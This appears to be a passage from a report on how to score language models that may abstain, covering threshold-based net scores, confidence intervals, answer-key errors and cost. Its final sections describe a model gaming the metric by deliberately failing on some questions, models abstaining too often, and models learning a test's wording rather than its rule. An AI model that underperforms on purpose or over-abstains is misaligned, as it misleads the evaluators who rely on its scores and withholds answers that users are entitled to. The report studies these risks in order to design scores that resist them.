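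Some measures that average over thresholds would still reward the system for answering less. Wu and colleagues divide the number of right answers by the number of wrong ones, each averaged over thresholds, and compare this ratio with the ratio for answering everything. With corrected confidences, the example system's ratio would be 1.8 times the ratio for answering everything. If the system stated almost 0% confidence for everything outside its top group, this factor would rise to 9.8. But users with thresholds below 0.2 would lose 28 correct answers, those with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 would lose 24, and the average of S(t) would fall from 0.757 to 0.681. On difficult mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.806 on the logarithm of this factor, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Some of that difference may reflect greater caution by their model.

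### Comparing two systems

The net score at a given threshold ranks systems fairly even if their coverage differs. Ravikumar points out that matching coverage instead measures how well each system ranks its own answers. To match coverage, the evaluator sorts each system's forced answers by confidence and keeps the same number from each.

Moon's external cutoff beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 mainly by letting through more answers. At equal coverage, the answers that passed the cutoff were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

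Small differences between two systems' scores need confidence intervals. A common method, the paired bootstrap, draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw keeps both systems' results on a question together, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

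For example, stated confidences score 0.06 lower than the top-group policy at t = 0.75. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.12 to just above zero. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would run from −0.08 to −0.04.

If the systems come from training experiments, the evaluator should also repeat the training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained each version three times and included the variation between runs in its intervals, which it set at 99% to allow for its five comparisons. On the net score multiplied by 1 − t, the separate component for selecting answers gained 0.018 over a simple confidence cutoff, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026. Making the training reward depend on the threshold gained more on average, 0.036, but that gain is less certain. Its interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the results of the three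 training runs ranged from −0.019 to 0.075.

Separating results by difficulty shows whether a system abstains mainly on hard questions or abstains often regardless of difficulty. The measure of difficulty must not depend on whether the system answered correctly, because selecting cases by their outcome recreates the forecaster's dilemma. Moon drew 50 PopQA questions from each tenth of the popularity range, so the obscurity of a question's subject can serve as the measure of difficulty.

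Ravikumar also wants results reported separately by subject, level of risk and population group. A system might abstain more on medical questions in Swahili than in English because its Swahili answers would be less accurate, or because it abstains more readily in Swahili even when its answers would be just as accurate. To distinguish these cases, Ravikumar suggests comparing the accuracy of the answers given in each language on questions of similar difficulty. With forced answers, an evaluator can also recalibrate the system's confidence separately in each language and compare how often it abstains at the same recalibrated confidence.

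### Who chooses the thresholds

No single threshold suits every use, so Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of thresholds. Readers can then look up the ranking that fits how much an error matters to them. If a user values an abstention less than a right answer and at least as much as a wrong one, those three values reduce to a single threshold. A curve of scores at thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore covers every such user.

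An average depends on how the evaluator weights the thresholds. For a policy that ignores the stated threshold, only the mean threshold m matters:

$$\text{average } S = \text{overall accuracy} + (1 - \text{coverage}) \times m$$

In the running example, always abstaining beats answering everything when m exceeds 0.66. An evaluator could therefore favour cautious systems by assuming demanding users, and should publish the weights before the test. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1. With this weighting over thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, stated confidences score 0.770 and corrected confidences score 0.782, and the policies in the table keep the same order.

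### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key distort scores more at high thresholds. Suppose a system always gives the true answer, but 6.5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the error rate that Ravikumar cites for MMLU. The grader marks 93.5% of the system's answers as right. Its net score is 0.35 instead of 1 at t = 0.9, and −0.30 at t = 0.95, which is lower than if it had always abstained. An evaluator therefore can't test a threshold of 95% with a key that is less than 95% accurate.

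Changing a few grades can also change the result of a close comparison. In Moon's comparison of the external cutoff with the "I abstain" line, changing about two of each model's 500 grades would have erased the cutoff's lead at t = 0.75, and changing about three would have done so at t = 0.9.

Automatic grading adds its own errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* required an exact match with a listed answer and then checked 150 replies by hand. Of the 62 the grader had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. The replies were chosen to cover different kinds of decision, so these figures don't give the overall error rate. Correcting the grading errors reduced the selector's advantage on TriviaQA only slightly, from 0.0183 to 0.0180.

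That audit took some useful precautions. The form hid which method had produced each reply and how the grader had marked it, and the researchers recalculated the results for every possible way of settling the unclear cases. However, ChatGPT proposed the labels and only one person reviewed them, so a second independent reviewer would have strengthened the audit.

An evaluator could also remove faulty questions before testing. Ravikumar recommends MMLU-Redux, which rechecks 5,700 MMLU questions across all 57 subjects.

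### Long answers that are partly right

The procedure works best for short answers. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, wrong and abstained. They call this division deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged replies such as "I would guess". Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with distinct answers and calls long replies an open problem.

An evaluator could apply the same score to individual facts. Suppose a good answer needs five facts, and a reply gets three right, gets one wrong and leaves one out. If the omission counts as an abstention, the net score is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4 at t = 0.5 and (3 − 3)/5 = 0 at t = 0.75. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides the answer into facts, and one early mistake can make several later statements wrong.

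Wu and colleagues faced this dependence in mathematical solutions, where replacing one step with "I don't know" can make the rest incoherent. Their model writes the whole solution and highlights the steps it is unsure about. They had no grades for individual steps, so they trained the model's confidence in each step using only whether the final answer was right.

A list of required facts also misses mistakes that nobody thought to list. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that medical answers could contain clinically relevant false statements without losing points on the grading checklist. Adding known types of error to the checklist helped only with those types. Checking the statements against retrieved sources caught some of the others.

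Strict fact-checking has the opposite weakness, because models trained on it can leave out useful content. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that rewards requiring support for every statement made answers safer but less detailed. Checklist rewards alone restored the detail, but the answers were no longer well supported. Combining both rewards worked best for the two small models tested. A score for long answers would therefore need to count omissions as well as false statements.

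### Questions with no answer

If a question has no answer, saying so is correct and should earn 1 point. "I don't know" should earn t, as it does on other questions, so that always abstaining still averages t. Suppose t is 0.50 and a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. If "I don't know" earned 1 point on those questions, always abstaining would average 0.625 instead of 0.50.

Many tests don't make this distinction. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and allowed them to reply "NA" if they didn't know the species. The share of invented names for which a model answered anyway ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the worst model, with the larger gpt-5 at 2.5%. A program that always printed "NA" would have had a perfect score, as it would on any test made up only of unanswerable questions.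 When the reply format can't separate "no such species" from "I don't know", the evaluator should report results on unanswerable questions separately.

### Cost

With three stated thresholds, a system must give six replies to each question: a forced answer, a confidence, an ordinary reply without a scoring rule and one reply per threshold. That is about 26,000 replies for SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. This may be expensive for models that reason at length, but an evaluator can do some of the runs on a random sample of questions.

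Testing small models takes less computing time than training them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used 35 hours of computing on one machine, including about 26 hours for training and about 7 for the main tests. These figures exclude the time people spent checking grades.

Ravikumar suggests that existing benchmarks first publish the new scores next to the old ones, and make the new scores the main result only if they change the rankings in ways that matter. Switching would also prevent direct comparison with past accuracy figures. Forced answers partly solve this because they give every system an accuracy figure, but that figure may be higher than the older one, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

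Ravikumar also warns that requiring a fixed form of abstention could favour companies that can retrain their models to use it. Evaluators usually run open models unmodified, with a standard prompt, so the benchmark should supply one that explains how to abstain.

Several companies have already improved abstention through training, so developers could reply that new scoring is unnecessary. Ravikumar accepts that such training helps but doubts that it works on questions where a model is confident but wrong. Ravikumar would stop calling new scoring necessary if training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a test like AbstentionBench.

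### Systems trained to the test

If the average score becomes important, developers will train on it. The danger with the Brier score alone was that a system could do well by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove a general condition that rules this out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A system can never gain by misstating its confidence or by deliberately answering wrongly if

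$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

for every c between 0 and 1, and if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence.

The average of S(t) meets this condition. A right answer receives 1 − (1 − c)²/2 and a wrong one (1 − c²)/2, so both fractions equal −1 and both rewards are 0.5 at c = 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging the net score over thresholds is safe with any continuous, non-negative weights that keep the average reward finite. An evaluator can therefore adapt the weights to different users without giving systems a reason to fail deliberately.

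The separate parts don't have this protection. If the example system answered only its top group and deliberately failed whenever it had to answer the other 60 questions, the resolution of its decision would rise from 0.056 to 0.217. But the average score calculated from its forced answers would be at most 0.68, compared with 0.7325 for honest effort. So the parts are useful for diagnosis but shouldn't determine a ranking.

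Training can also teach a system the wording of the test instead of the rule. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with randomly chosen thresholds in the prompt, its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0. They got better results by training it to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. An evaluator can check for these problems with private questions, reworded instructions and unannounced thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, for example, trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested at 0.65 and 0.85.

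Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can affect the confidence a model learns to state. If 6.5% of the answer key used in training were wrong, a system that was certain of the true answer would get the best score by stating about 93.5% confidence. If answering required 95% confidence, the system would then abstain even on questions it always got right.
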